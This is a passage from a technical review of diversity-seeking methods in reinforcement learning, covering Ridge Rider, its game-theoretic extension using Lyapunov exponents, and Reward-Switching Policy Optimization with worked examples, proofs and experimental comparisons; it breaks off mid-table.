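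The experiments used 20 random trees at each of four depths, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Ridge Rider and gradient descent each had a budget of 100,000 steps, and Ridge Rider explored up to six ridges at each branching point. Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the solutions. Gradient descent found at most 50% at any depth, whether it started from random policies or from the saddle. Following random directions from the saddle also did poorly, so Ridge Rider's advantage came from following the eigenvectors and not merely from trying many directions.

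The researchers compared the full algorithm with a version that chose eigenvectors at the start and never updated them, using trees of depth 12 and ten random seeds. The simpler version was competitive, so most of the benefit in the trees seems to come from choosing good initial directions. On MNIST, however, the updates were essential. The trees also suit the method because a table, unlike a neural network, gives every decision its own parameters.

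### Symmetry and the lever game

Some of Ridge Rider's most unusual results concern equivalent solutions. In the lever game, two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. The payoff is 1 for seven of the levers, 0.8 for two and 0.6 for one.

Two players who train together do best by settling on one of the seven levers that pay 1. A player who meets a stranger trained in the same way has a one-in-seven chance of picking the same lever, so the expected payoff is about 0.14. Choosing between the two 0.8 levers gives 0.4 on average. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.6 lever, because it is the only one with that payoff.

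The eigenvalues reveal this without anyone listing the symmetries. If a loss has N interchangeable groups of m parameters each, with N greater than 2, then the Hessian at a point that respects the symmetry has at most

n − m(N − 2)

distinct eigenvalues. With ten parameters, one per lever, and seven levers interchangeable, there are at most 10 − 1 × (7 − 2) = 5. Ridges with the same eigenvalue have no natural order, so "ridge 3" may lead to one lever in one run and a different lever in the next. A ridge with an eigenvalue of its own leads to the same lever every time.

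Players can use this by agreeing on a procedure beforehand. Each player runs the algorithm several times independently, measures how well policies with the same fingerprint from different runs play together, and uses the fingerprint with the highest average score. Parker-Holder and colleagues did this with 25 runs and repeated the experiment five times. Seven ridges led to levers with a reward of 1 that matched badly across runs, two led to the 0.8 levers, and one led to the 0.6 lever, with an average reward of 0.6. The procedure therefore picked the 0.6 lever, which is the best one for playing with strangers.

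This treatment of symmetry can be a drawback for someone who wants to find every solution. Parker-Holder and colleagues aim to group equivalent solutions or to explore only one from each group. If a symmetrical field has four equally rewarding landmarks, the routes to them are all equivalent in this sense, so a search that explored one solution per group would stop after finding one route.

### Coloured digits

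Another experiment used Colored MNIST to look for a kind of solution that ordinary training misses. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They also colour the images to match the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A network that relies on colour therefore does well in training and very badly on the test set.

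The researchers want accuracy on unfamiliar data but do not train on it directly. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If training optimised test accuracy directly, test accuracy would no longer be a good measure of how well a model handles unfamiliar data. Their general proposal is to produce several solutions from the training data alone and then choose among them with separate validation data.

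For the coloured digits, they modified the algorithm to look for a direction with the same negative curvature in both training sets. No such direction normally exists for the raw images, so they also trained the early part of the network to produce features on which the two Hessians agreed.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |
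| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation, an earlier method designed for this kind of problem, was about seven points more accurate on the test set. Ridge Rider still scored above the 50% chance level, so it had largely avoided the misleading colour. But each run followed one consistent ridge, so the experiment provides evidence that the method can avoid an easy solution, but little evidence of how many different solutions it can find.

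### Noisy Hessians in reinforcement learning

In most reinforcement learning tasks nobody can compute the expected return exactly. The experimenter has to estimate the gradient and the Hessian from sampled runs, and the Hessian is the harder of the two. For a run with return R and log-probability ℓ, the gradient of J is the average of R∇ℓ, while its Hessian is the average of

R · ( ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ + ∇²ℓ )

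The first part multiplies ∇ℓ by itself, and ∇ℓ already adds up the randomness of every action in the run.

A policy with a single parameter shows how quickly the noise grows. Suppose that it chooses left or right with equal probability for 100 steps, and that every run has a return of 1, so the true first and second derivatives of J are zero. An estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 5 for the first derivative and about 35 for the second. For long runs, the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps for the first derivative and with the number of steps for the second.

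Errors in the Hessian also rotate its eigenvectors. If two eigenvalues are 0.1 apart and sampling adds an error of 0.05 to the entry that links their directions, both eigenvectors rotate by 22.5 degrees. Their overlap with the true directions falls to 0.92, below the 0.95 limit that Parker-Holder and colleagues used in the exact tree experiment to decide whether Ridge Rider was still on the same ridge.

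They tested a version with sampled Hessians, using 100 samples for each estimate and ten random trees at each depth. It clearly beat a standard policy-gradient method at depths 4 and 6, and had some advantage on larger trees. They describe these results as only indicative because the task is so simple. The obstacles they name to scaling the method include noise, finding eigenvectors away from the extremes of the spectrum, and following those eigenvectors reliably.

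Zhou and colleagues later tried Ridge Rider as a baseline for reward switching. They report that it "basically diverges" in all four of their domains, which ranged from the field with four landmarks to StarCraft battles, and they attribute this to the high variance of policy gradients. They left the method out of their comparisons, so there are no scores showing how badly it failed or whether different settings might have helped. The failure is still strong evidence against using the original algorithm for deep reinforcement learning, because it diverged even on the landmark field, a small task by the standards of the subject.

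### From saddles to games with several losses

Ridge Rider assumes that all the parameters are trained to reduce a single loss. In many games each player has a separate loss, and reducing one player's loss can increase another's. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues, 2022) extends Ridge Rider to such games. An earlier version appeared at a workshop in 2021.

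With two losses, the matrix of second derivatives need not be symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex. When an eigenvalue is complex, learning circles around a point, and there may be no fixed downhill direction to follow. Boundaries between solutions can also lie far from any saddle. Lorraine and colleagues therefore look for *bifurcations*, places where a small change in the starting parameters leads to a very different outcome. With only one loss, saddles are the only relevant kind of bifurcation.

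They find such places with a measure based on the Lyapunov exponent, a quantity from the study of dynamical systems that describes how fast neighbouring paths separate. One training update turns the current parameters into new ones, and a matrix A describes how it stretches or shrinks a small displacement. For a displacement d of length 1 and a training run of k steps, the measure is the average of

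log ‖ A d ‖²

over those steps, with A recomputed at each one. A positive value means that the paths separate, and a negative value means that they come together.

In the two-parameter example with α = 0.1, one gradient step at the origin multiplies a displacement in x by 1.4 and one in y by 1.1, so the measure is log 1.4² = 0.67 in x and log 1.1² = 0.19 in y. At the minimum (1, 0), the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.5, and the values are −3.2 and −1.4. The measure is high where nearby paths separate and low where they converge, so one can search for a good branching point by using gradient ascent to maximize it.

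From that point, the extended algorithm, Generalized Ridge Rider, moves copies both ways along the directions of fastest separation. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains each copy, and the search can branch again if training ends at a point where some displacements still grow. The choice of learning algorithm matters because some game solutions are stable under one algorithm and unstable under another.

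Lorraine and colleagues tested this on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player's policy has five parameters, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The loss is 2 when both always defect and 1 when both cooperate. Twenty random starts with plain gradient descent all ended near 2. Another twenty used LOLA, a learning method that takes the opponent's learning into account, and ended between 1.00 and 1.40, so neither set found both kinds of solution. Branching from a tuned starting point, with at most 20 branches, found losses from 1 to 2 with either learning method. Branching from an untuned random point ended in defection on every branch, so the method's success in this test depended on the starting point.

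They also reduced the computation needed to find eigenvectors. On the MNIST task, their estimator reached 89% accuracy with 100,000 Hessian-vector products, against 83% for the original. With a million, the two reached 93% and 91%. In their largest test, they calculated the exponents for generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks in which one produces artificial data and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data. Each calculation took fewer than 1,000 evaluations of both networks' gradients, compared with about 50,000 to train five such pairs. At each of two step sizes, the starting scale with the highest exponent also gave the best set of five pairs. The relation was weaker across step sizes, where one setting with an exponent of 0.85 did better than another with 6.49.

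These experiments extended the method to games and reduced the computation it needed, but they did not include reinforcement learning tasks with long sampled runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers calculated the expected return exactly, as Parker-Holder and colleagues had done for the trees. Lorraine's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2023), has a chapter covering the same prisoner's dilemma, MNIST and generative-network tests. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning have remained interested in the Hessian as a guide to alternative solutions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) cites Ridge Rider and, as its title indicates, concerns the null space of the Hessian, the directions in which the loss has no curvature.

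## 2022: how reward switching works

Zhou and colleagues built Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO) on ordinary policy gradients, so it needs no second derivatives. Like the methods of 2019 and 2020, it compares each new policy with the reference policies, but it applies the novelty test to single trajectories. RSPO keeps the task reward for a trajectory that every reference policy would be unlikely to produce. If any reference policy could easily have produced the trajectory, RSPO replaces the task reward with a reward for being different.

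### Scoring a trajectory by its likelihood

To score a trajectory τ against a reference policy πⱼ, RSPO looks up the probability that πⱼ gives to each action the agent took. The score is the *negative log-likelihood*,

NLL(τ; πⱼ) = −Σ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

summed over the steps t of the run. An action that the reference would certainly take adds nothing, and a rare action adds a lot. The average score over the new policy's trajectories is the diversity measure, which is a *cross-entropy*:

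D(π, πⱼ) = E[ NLL(τ; πⱼ) ], with τ drawn from π.

A more common way to compare two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some policy-gradient algorithms limit in order to keep each update small. The two measures differ by one term:

KL(π, πⱼ) = D(π, πⱼ) − entropy(π)

Because of this term, maximising the KL divergence also rewards low entropy, which is lowest when a policy always picks the same action in a given state. Suppose the reference goes right with probability 0.9, up with 0.05 and down with 0.05. A policy that always goes up and a policy that chooses evenly between up and down both have a cross-entropy of 3.00 per step, because neither ever goes right. The KL divergence is 3.00 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second. Maximising KL would therefore favour the policy that always goes up, and a policy that settles on one action early stops trying alternatives.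 Zhou and colleagues chose cross-entropy for this reason.

Cross-entropy is not a true distance metric, because swapping the two policies changes its value and a policy's cross-entropy with itself is its own entropy, which is usually above zero. Fu and colleagues prove that iterative search can match the total reward of joint search at half the threshold. Their proof assumes that D is a true distance metric, so it does not cover RSPO.

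### Ten steps, right or up

A reference policy might go right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1 in every state, for ten steps. Each step to the right adds −log 0.9 = 0.105 to a run's score, and each step up adds −log 0.1 = 2.303. A run that goes right ten times scores 1.05. A policy that chooses at random goes up five times on average, so its average score is 12.04. RSPO sets the novelty threshold δ to a fraction α of this average, so α = 0.5 gives δ = 6.02.

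| Steps up, out of ten | Negative log-likelihood | Novelty test at δ = 6.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | fails |
| 1 | 3.25 | fails |
| 2 | 5.45 | fails |
| 3 | 7.65 | passes |
| 5 | 12.04 | passes |
| 10 | 23.03 | passes |

The score depends only on how many upward steps the agent takes, not on when it takes them or what they achieve. Three steps into a wall score the same as three steps towards a new landmark, because the test measures only how unusual the actions are for the reference policy.

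Zhang and colleagues fed their autoencoders short stretches of a run. Scoring the complete run instead lets two routes share a corridor without penalty, because a run with seven ordinary steps followed by three unusual ones still passes.

Runs of the old policy can also pass the test. The old policy goes up three or more times in about 7% of its runs, so a perfect copy would still earn task reward that often.

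### A filter instead of a bonus

The simplest way to use the measure would be to add it to the return as a novelty bonus:

J(π) + Σ βⱼ D(π, πⱼ)

Zhou and colleagues call this the soft objective and give three reasons for avoiding it. Cross-entropy has a value at every step of every run, so it can move the solution away from a local optimum of the task, as bonuses generally do. The experimenter would probably have to reduce the weights βⱼ during training, which is difficult with many reference policies. The experimenter also has to estimate each D from sampled runs, so every new reference adds noise to the objective.

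Their attempts to tune a related baseline support these objections. The baseline trained a whole population at once with the cross-entropy bonus. They tried seven weights for the bonus in each domain, from 0.001 to 1, and training converged only with 0.001.

RSPO uses *trajectory filtering*. For each trajectory, let φⱼ(τ) be 1 if NLL(τ; πⱼ) ≥ δ and 0 otherwise, and let φ(τ) be the product of all the φⱼ(τ), so that φ(τ) = 1 only if the trajectory passes against every reference. The filtering objective is

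J_filter(π) = E[ φ(τ) · R(τ) ]

where R(τ) is the discounted task return. A trajectory that fails against even one reference counts as if it had earned nothing. Zhou and colleagues compare the idea to the clipping in PPO, which stops rewarding a change to the policy once the change goes too far.

Filtering is stricter than a constraint on the average. Suppose a new policy chooses at the start of each run, with equal probability, to go right ten times or up ten times. Its average score is (1.05 + 23.03)/2 = 12.04, well above the threshold of 6.02, although half of its runs repeat the old solution. Under the filter, those runs receive no reward, so the policy can improve by always going up.

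Sun and colleagues' method has a similar aim and ends a run once its novelty falls too low. The agent keeps the reward it earned before the run ended, whereas RSPO withholds the reward for the whole run. Zhou and colleagues' main objection is that the earlier method doesn't encourage exploration after a run fails, so it may need too many samples on hard tasks. RSPO's filter has the same problem when used alone.

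### Why filtering alone can starve training

If most runs fail, few remain to learn from. In the ten-step example, an untrained policy that moves at random goes up at least three times in about 95% of its runs, so few runs fail at first with α = 0.5. With α = 1.5 the threshold rises to 18.06, and a run needs eight steps up to pass, which happens in only 5.5% of random runs. In a batch of 256 runs, about 14 would keep any task reward they earned, and some of those would have earned none. With α = 2 the threshold is 24.08, which is higher than the score for going up all ten times, so no run could pass.

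If every run in a batch fails, all the returns are zero, and so is the policy gradient. If only a few pass, the gradient is still correct on average but very noisy. Zhou and colleagues report considerable noise early in training and use large batches to reduce it. For one game, they collect 12,800 steps per update, or 256 runs of 50 steps.

That game, Monster-Hunt, shows how the filter can fail. Two players on a five-by-five grid can safely eat apples, or they can earn more by catching a monster together. The first round finds the apple-eating strategy. When the researchers trained a second policy with the filter alone, the share of accepted trajectories stayed low throughout training. The policy remained close to apple-eating and rarely produced a trajectory from which it could learn anything else. On the field with four landmarks, the filter was enough, and the researchers used no other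 novelty term.

### Switching the reward

The full method also learns from the rejected trajectories, by giving them an intrinsic reward. The switching objective is

J_switch(π) = E[ φ(τ) · R(τ) + λ · Σ (1 − φⱼ(τ)) · NLL(τ; πⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over the reference policies and λ sets the size of the intrinsic reward. The first term gives task reward to trajectories that pass every test. The second gives a trajectory the negative log-likelihood for each reference it failed against. No trajectory receives both kinds of reward. If a run differs enough from the first reference but not from the second, it loses its task reward and earns intrinsic reward only for moving away from the second.

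A round of RSPO repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of trajectories.
2. Compute the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory under each reference policy and compare it with that reference's threshold.
3. Leave the task rewards on the trajectories that pass every test.
4. Replace the rewards on the others with intrinsic rewards, counting only the references they failed against.
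5. Update the policy with PPO.

After the round, the finished policy joins the references.

In the ten-step example with λ = 0.1, a policy that goes right every time earns 0.11, one that goes up once earns 0.33, and one that goes up twice earns 0.54. The intrinsic reward increases with every upward step, so even a policy that fails every test can learn which way to move. At three steps up, the policy receives the task reward instead of the intrinsic reward.

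This works only if λ is small enough. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1. With λ = 1, going up twice would earn an intrinsic reward of 5.45, while going up three times and reaching the goal would earn only 1. The best policy under the switching objective would go up exactly twice and fail the novelty test every time. The intrinsic reward in this example holds the policy just outside the permitted region, although Zhou and colleagues remark that it constantly pushes the policy towards that region. Passing the test earns more here only if λ is below 1/5.45, or about 0.18.

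### Rewards for new actions and for new outcomes

The intrinsic reward in the switching objective breaks down into one payment per step,

−log πⱼ(a | s)

which Zhou and colleagues call behaviour-driven. A step up earns 2.30 and a step to the right earns 0.105, both multiplied by λ. This is the default, and it increases exactly the quantity that the novelty test measures.

They also saw a weakness in it: an agent can collect this reward through small changes of action that nobody watching would notice. They therefore added a reward-driven version, which pays for outcomes the reference policy did not meet. After each round, a neural network learns to predict the task reward from the state and action, using only runs of the policy just found. In later rounds, the intrinsic reward at each step is the squared error of this prediction,

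|f(s, a) − r|²

where f is the prediction and r the task reward the agent actually received. On the landmark field, a predictor trained on runs to the east landmark has seen a reward there and nowhere else. If it predicts 0 at the north landmark, where the agent receives 1, the intrinsic reward is 1.

Zhang and colleagues had also used a trained network's error to detect novelty, but their autoencoders reconstructed states. Predicting rewards instead ignores differences that have nothing to do with the task, such as the tilt of a robot's body. But where rewards are rare, a network that always predicts 0 is nearly always right, even in places the reference never visited, so the reward-driven term gives little guidance until the agent happens to find a new source of reward.

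RSPO can add the two intrinsic rewards together with separate weights, but the novelty test still uses only the negative log-likelihood. A rejected run that finds a new kind of reward therefore earns intrinsic reward for it, but the task reward stays at zero until the run's actions are unusual enough.

### Setting a threshold for each reference

A single value of δ would treat reference policies unequally, because negative log-likelihoods depend on how consistently a reference acts. RSPO therefore gives each reference a threshold of its own:

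δⱼ = α · D(π_random, πⱼ)

To find it, the experimenter runs a completely random policy and averages the negative log-likelihood of its actions under πⱼ. The factor α stays the same for every round of a task.

Suppose a later reference moves right with probability 0.99. Each step up now adds 4.61 to a run's score, so a run would pass the old threshold of 6.02 after only two steps up. But the random policy's average score against this reference is 23.08, and the new threshold is half of that, 11.54. A run with two steps up scores 9.29 and fails, while a run with three scores 13.89 and passes, so a run still needs three unusual steps to pass.

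The rule works badly when the reference goes left and right about equally often. If the reference goes right with probability 0.6, the random policy scores 7.14 and the threshold is 3.57. Going right ten times gets the lowest possible score, 5.11, still above the threshold, so every run passes. In this example, with α = 0.5, the filter has no effect when the reference's probability of going right is between about 0.32 and 0.68.

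Running a random policy takes almost no compute, and unlike the default threshold of Sun and colleagues, the rule doesn't depend on luck with seeds. But a random policy doesn't show how far apart the task's solutions are, so the experimenter still has to tune α for each task.

### Smoothing the switch

With many references, the intrinsic reward can vary sharply from one trajectory to the next, which can destabilise training. If one trajectory is too similar to a single reference and a comparable trajectory is too similar to five, the second may receive about five times as much reward.

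Smoothed switching replaces each φⱼ(τ) in the intrinsic term with its average over the batch. If 80% of the trajectories pass against reference j, the factor 1 − φⱼ becomes 0.2 for every trajectory in the batch. Taken literally, the formula then also gives some intrinsic reward to trajectories that passed, so the two kinds of reward overlap. This overlap shrinks to zero as the share of passing trajectories approaches 100%. Zhou and colleagues used smoothing in the experiments with ten or more rounds.

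### The equivalence proof

Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, maximising the filtering objective gives the same answer as maximising the task return under a strict novelty constraint. The constraint uses a different measure from the average:

D_filter(π, πⱼ) = the lowest NLL(τ; πⱼ) among all trajectories that π can produce

so it requires even the least unusual trajectory of the new policy to reach δ. The proof makes three assumptions.

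1. The task has finitely many states and actions, every run has the same length, and no reward is negative.
2. There are M policies that all achieve the highest possible return, J*, and any two of them differ by at least δ under D_filter.
3. Every trajectory that an optimal policy can produce earns a positive return.

A policy that meets the constraint produces only trajectories that pass the filter, so its return is unchanged. By the second assumption, some such policy reaches J*. A policy that breaks the constraint sometimes produces a trajectory that fails, and the filter sets that trajectory's return to zero. Since no reward is negative, this cannot raise the policy's return, so a policy that was below J* stays below it. If the policy was optimal, the lost return was positive by the third assumption, so its filtered return falls below J*. Maximizing the filtered return therefore gives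 a policy that meets the constraint and is globally optimal. Repeating the argument gives M distinct global optima in M rounds.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument fails when rewards can be negative, because a failed trajectory counts as zero, which is better than a loss. An agent facing penalties could then gain by imitating an old policy, as it could when Sun and colleagues end runs early. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a constant to every reward, which leaves the best policies unchanged when every run has the same length. But runs vary in length in Escalation, one of their own games. Two players earn 1 each every time they step together onto a moving light. If only one steps onto it, that player receives a penalty that grows with the length of the cooperation, and the game ends. A constant large enough to cancel the penalty would also reward the players for making the game last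 longer.

The assumption of several equally good optima is harder to accept, since the method is meant to find solutions of different value. On the hard version of the landmark field, the rewards range from 1 to 1.3, so only one landmark is best. Suppose one solution earns 1, another earns 0.9, and round one has found the better one. Suppose also that a variation on the better one still earns 1 but, because of chance events in the task, passes the novelty test in only 95% of runs. Its filtered return is 0.95, higher than the different solution's 0.9, so the policy that maximizes the filtering objective breaks the constraint. If both solutions earned 1, the different one would have the higher filtered return, as the proof requires.

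The induction also has a gap, because assuming that M well-separated optima exist does not prevent an earlier round from choosing a policy that lies between them. For example, a policy that divides its visits evenly among four equal landmarks is also a global optimum. If round one found this policy, it would become a reference that could produce all four direct routes, and every one of those routes might then fail the test.

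The constraint is too strict for ordinary neural networks. When a network chooses between a few actions, it normally gives each of them at least a tiny probability. In the ten-step example, any such policy can go right ten times, however rarely, so D_filter is 1.05 for all of them and none can reach 6.02. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that a trained policy almost never produces the forbidden trajectories. This is reasonable in practice, since a policy that goes up with probability 0.9 at every step fails the test in fewer than one run in a million. In their training curves, the share of accepted trajectories also stays at 100% late in training. But training then achieves only a high probability of passing, which is weaker than the constraint in the theorem.

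A second theorem covers the switching objective and adds a condition on λ. A rejected trajectory scores less than δ against each reference it fails, so with k references its intrinsic reward is below λkδ. The proof requires λ to be at most Δ/(kδ), where Δ is the gap between J* and the best filtered return of any policy that breaks the constraint.

As defined, that gap is zero, because a policy can follow the new optimum almost always and break the constraint once in a million runs, or even more rarely, which brings its filtered return arbitrarily close to J*. No positive λ then satisfies the condition. The theorem seems repairable, because a policy that rarely fails also rarely collects the intrinsic reward, and the proof omits this factor. In a task without chance events, restoring it shows that any λ up to J*/(kδ) is enough. For the ten-step example with J* = 1, the limit is 0.17 with one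 reference and 0.06 with three. This repair covers only the behaviour-driven reward, because the prediction error is not tied to δ.

Zhou and colleagues observe that RSPO finds many local optima in practice, although the theorems cover only global optima. They leave the theory for local optima to future work.

### Solutions on the boundary

The ten-step example can also produce the kind of boundary solution that Zhou and colleagues warn about, which is not a local optimum of the task. Suppose that going right every time earns a reward of 1, each of the first few steps up reduces the reward by 0.05, and going up every time is a separate solution that earns 0.8. With α = 0.5, the best run that passes the test goes up three times and earns 0.85, so round two ends there and misses the separate solution. If the experimenter then removed the constraint and continued training, the policy would drift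 back to going right every time.

Raising α to 1 solves the problem in this case. A run then needs five steps up, which leaves a return of 0.75, and going up every time becomes the better choice. The right α depends on how quickly the return falls near the old solution and how good the next solution is, and the experimenter knows neither in advance. Continuing to train a policy without the constraint would at least show whether it is a boundary solution.

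### How sensitive the method is to its settings

The researchers treat α as the most important setting because it determines which trajectories keep their task reward. They tested it on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, by training a second policy with each of four values of α and comparing it with the first. They scored each pair by population diversity, the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the policies' actions. For two policies with similarity s, this score is 1 − s², which is 0 if they act identically and approaches 1 as they become entirely different.

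| α | Population diversity of the two policies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.604 |
| 1.0 | 0.676 |
| 1.5 | 0.687 |
| 2.0 | 0.748 |

With α = 0.5, the filter could accept every trajectory from the start, and the second policy was no more different from the first than one from an ordinary restart. With α = 1.5 or 2, the filter rejected many trajectories early on, and the policy explored for a long time before its trajectories began to pass. With α = 1, the share of accepted trajectories dropped at the start and then rose quickly and smoothly to 100%.

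Zhou and colleagues recommend starting at α = 1 and aiming for this pattern. The experimenter should lower α if the filter rejects too much data at the start, and raise it if acceptance stays high throughout the early stage. This advice is useful because it doesn't require knowing what the solutions look like. The diversity scores are weaker evidence because they measure differences in actions. A higher α forces the second policy to choose actions that the first would rarely choose, so the score would probably rise even if the robot's way of walking hardly changed.

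The weight of the behaviour-driven reward mattered less. On the same robot, weights of 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 gave diversity scores of 0.640, 0.621, 0.697 and 0.697. The researchers attribute this to the way PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action was, which removes much of the difference in scale.

In tests on a small StarCraft battle, reward-driven weights of 0, 0.05 and 0.2 all produced a second policy that looked different from the first. Turning the reward off slowed training, and a weight that made it much larger than the task reward could make training unstable. The paper suggests starting with a behaviour-driven weight of 1 and no reward-driven term.

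The final settings were at or close to these starting points for the simulated robots, but further away for the other tasks.

| Task | α | Behaviour-driven weight | Reward-driven weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with four landmarks | 0.5 | not used | not used |
| Monster-Hunt and Escalation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four simulated robots | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| StarCraft, two marines against one enemy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
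| StarCraft, two large units against 64 enemies | 0.3 | 5 | 0 |

With the automatic rule, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a threshold for each reference, but the best α still varied nearly fourfold between tasks. An α of 0.5 was the chosen setting for the landmark field but was too low to help on Humanoid.

Later rounds remain harder than early ones at any setting, because each new reference adds a constraint. Zhou and colleagues say that a round can fail by breaking a constraint or returning to an earlier strategy, and that the resulting policies usually look the same as old ones. Two of the four researchers, Fu and Wu, returned to weighted constraints in Fu and colleagues' 2023 work, which adjusts the weights automatically during training.

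## What reward switching recovered, and what it cost in task reward

Zhou and colleagues tested RSPO on four kinds of task. For the landmark field and two grid games, they could work out the solutions in advance and count how many each method found. No such list exists for the simulated robots and StarCraft battles, so they judged the trained policies by watching them. Every method in a comparison trained the same number of policies for the same total number of steps, on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

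They compared RSPO with ten other methods, though not with all of them on every task.

| Method | How it looks for different policies |
|---|---|
| Restarts | Runs PPO from several random seeds |
| DIPG | Trains in sequence, with a bonus for visiting different states from the reference policies |
| PBT-CE | Trains all policies at once, with RSPO's cross-entropy measure as a bonus |
| DvD | Trains all policies at once and rewards differences in their actions |
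| TrajDiv | Trains all policies at once and rewards differences in action probabilities along trajectories |
| SMERL | Trains one network with an extra input that selects a behaviour, and rewards differences once the return is high |
| Random network distillation (RND) | Adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, to find a single high-scoring policy |
| MAVEN | Explores with a team of agents that share a random signal |
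| RPG | Trains in copies of the game with randomly altered rewards |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | Evolves an archive that keeps the best policy of each behaviour type |

### Four landmarks

The landmark field has three versions. In the easy version, the landmarks stay in fixed positions north, east, south and west of the start. In the medium version, they appear at random positions in each run, so a strategy means heading for a particular landmark wherever it is. The hard version also gives the landmarks unequal sizes and rewards. The researchers trained seven policies with each method and repeated this with five random seeds.

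RSPO found all four landmarks in its first four rounds at every level of difficulty, using only the filter and no intrinsic reward. This is a modest achievement on the easy field, because seven restarts would find 3.5 landmarks on average if each restart were equally likely to end at any of the four, and DIPG found all four in four of its five runs. On the two harder versions, DIPG did no better than restarts.

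Zhou and colleagues suggest that DIPG failed there because their version compares only the states that policies visit. When the landmarks move from run to run, the same policy can cross quite different parts of the field, which can hide the difference between policies. RSPO compares the actions that policies take in the same state, so a change of layout affects both policies equally.

On the hard field, RSPO was the only method that learned to reach the smallest landmark, which gives the highest reward. A version that used cross-entropy as an ordinary bonus, without the filter, never reached a landmark smaller than the second-largest. Both versions measured novelty the same way, so this is fairly good evidence that the filter made the difference.

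### Monster-Hunt and its many waiting places

Monster-Hunt, the grid game with apples and a monster, has far more solutions. At each step the monster moves one square towards the nearer player. A player who meets it alone loses 2, but if both players meet it together, each gains 5. An apple is worth 2 in the paper's main text and 1 in its appendix. Either way, catching the monster together gives each player more reward than an apple does.

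Over 20 rounds, RSPO found four types of strategy: eating apples, waiting together in a corner, waiting together at an edge, and chasing the monster. Restarts, DIPG and RND found only apple-eating. Waiting works because the monster comes to the players, but chasing is faster. A monster four squares away reaches the players in four steps if they stand still and in two if they walk towards it.

RPG, the method that Tang and colleagues designed for such games, found every type except waiting at an edge. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as apples eaten and monsters caught. It draws new weights at random, trains policies in the altered games and then tries them in the original one. For the one-shot stag hunt, Tang and colleagues proved that N draws find the stag solution with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, whatever the penalty for hunting alone. Five draws succeed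 at least 92% of the time. With a payoff of −100 for hunting alone, five ordinary restarts would succeed at most about 9% of the time. But RPG requires the experimenter to know which features make up the reward, whereas RSPO needs only the rewards the agent receives.

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of RSPO to see which ones it needed.

| Version of RSPO | Types of strategy found in 20 rounds |
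|---|---|
| Complete method | 4 |
| Behaviour-driven reward only | 3 (all except chasing) |
| Novelty bonus on every run, no switching | 2 |
| Filter only, no intrinsic reward | 1 |

The filter-only version stayed with the apples because too few of its runs passed. The version with only the behaviour-driven reward left the apples but never learned to chase. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the large number of waiting strategies. A pair that waits in the top-left corner takes very different actions from a pair that waits in the bottom-right, so the second can pass the novelty test against the first. Both are stable solutions with similar returns. A search that rewards only unusual actions can keep finding new places to wait, round after round.

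The reward-prediction bonus favours chasing over waiting in a new place, probably because it grows with the number of catches. Suppose each earlier policy waits in a corner, and its predictor outputs 5 for a catch in that corner and 0 elsewhere. A catch in a new place then has a squared error of 25. A pair that waits in a new place gets this bonus too, but a pair that chases the monster makes roughly twice as many catches in the same time, so its total bonus is roughly twice as large. The behaviour-driven reward is the same for unusual moves whether or not they lead to a catch. RSPO gives either bonus only to runs that fail the novelty test, but by the time the runs pass, the policy may already have begun to chase. A real predictor might generalise from one corner to another, which would shrink the bonus, so this is only a plausible explanation.

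The comparison also shows only whether each type appeared, not how reliably it appeared across seeds, so some types may be missing by chance. RSPO's 20 policies belonged to four types, so 16 of the 20 rounds repeated a type it had already found, though many of the repeats used a different meeting place.

### Escalation and its ladder of solutions

Escalation, the game with the moving light, has a separate solution for each number of steps the players share. If both players plan to stop after ten steps, each earns 10, one for every shared step. A player who stops sooner earns less, and one who steps onto the light alone after the tenth step loses 0.9 × 10 and keeps only 1. Neither player gains by changing plan, and the same argument works for any other number of steps.

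Ordinary training rarely gets far up this ladder. Looking only one move ahead, a player who has shared L steps gains by taking another if the partner will do the same with probability above

0.9L / (1 + 0.9L)

which is 47% after one shared step and 90% after ten. An untrained partner, choosing at random among five moves, picks the right one about 20% of the time.

Restarts, DIPG and RND found no cooperative solution. RSPO learned to cooperate for the whole game in its second round, and over ten rounds it found an average of 7.7 distinct solutions across three seeds. Smoothing the intrinsic reward helped, because the many closely spaced solutions made training unstable. Without smoothing, RSPO found about as many solutions as RPG. Zhou and colleagues did not run population-based methods on either grid game because they said so many solutions would require a very large population.

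### When the experimenter can list the behaviours

PGA-MAP-Elites, which Nilsson and Cully published in 2021, found ten solutions in Escalation. It divides possible behaviour into cells according to a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers that the experimenter designs, and keeps the best policy for each cell. For Escalation, Zhou and colleagues used the number of shared steps as the descriptor and created ten cells. For the landmark field, they used the landmark nearest to the agent. The results below are averages over three seeds.

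| Number of distinct solutions | PGA-MAP-Elites | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy landmark field | 4 | 4 |
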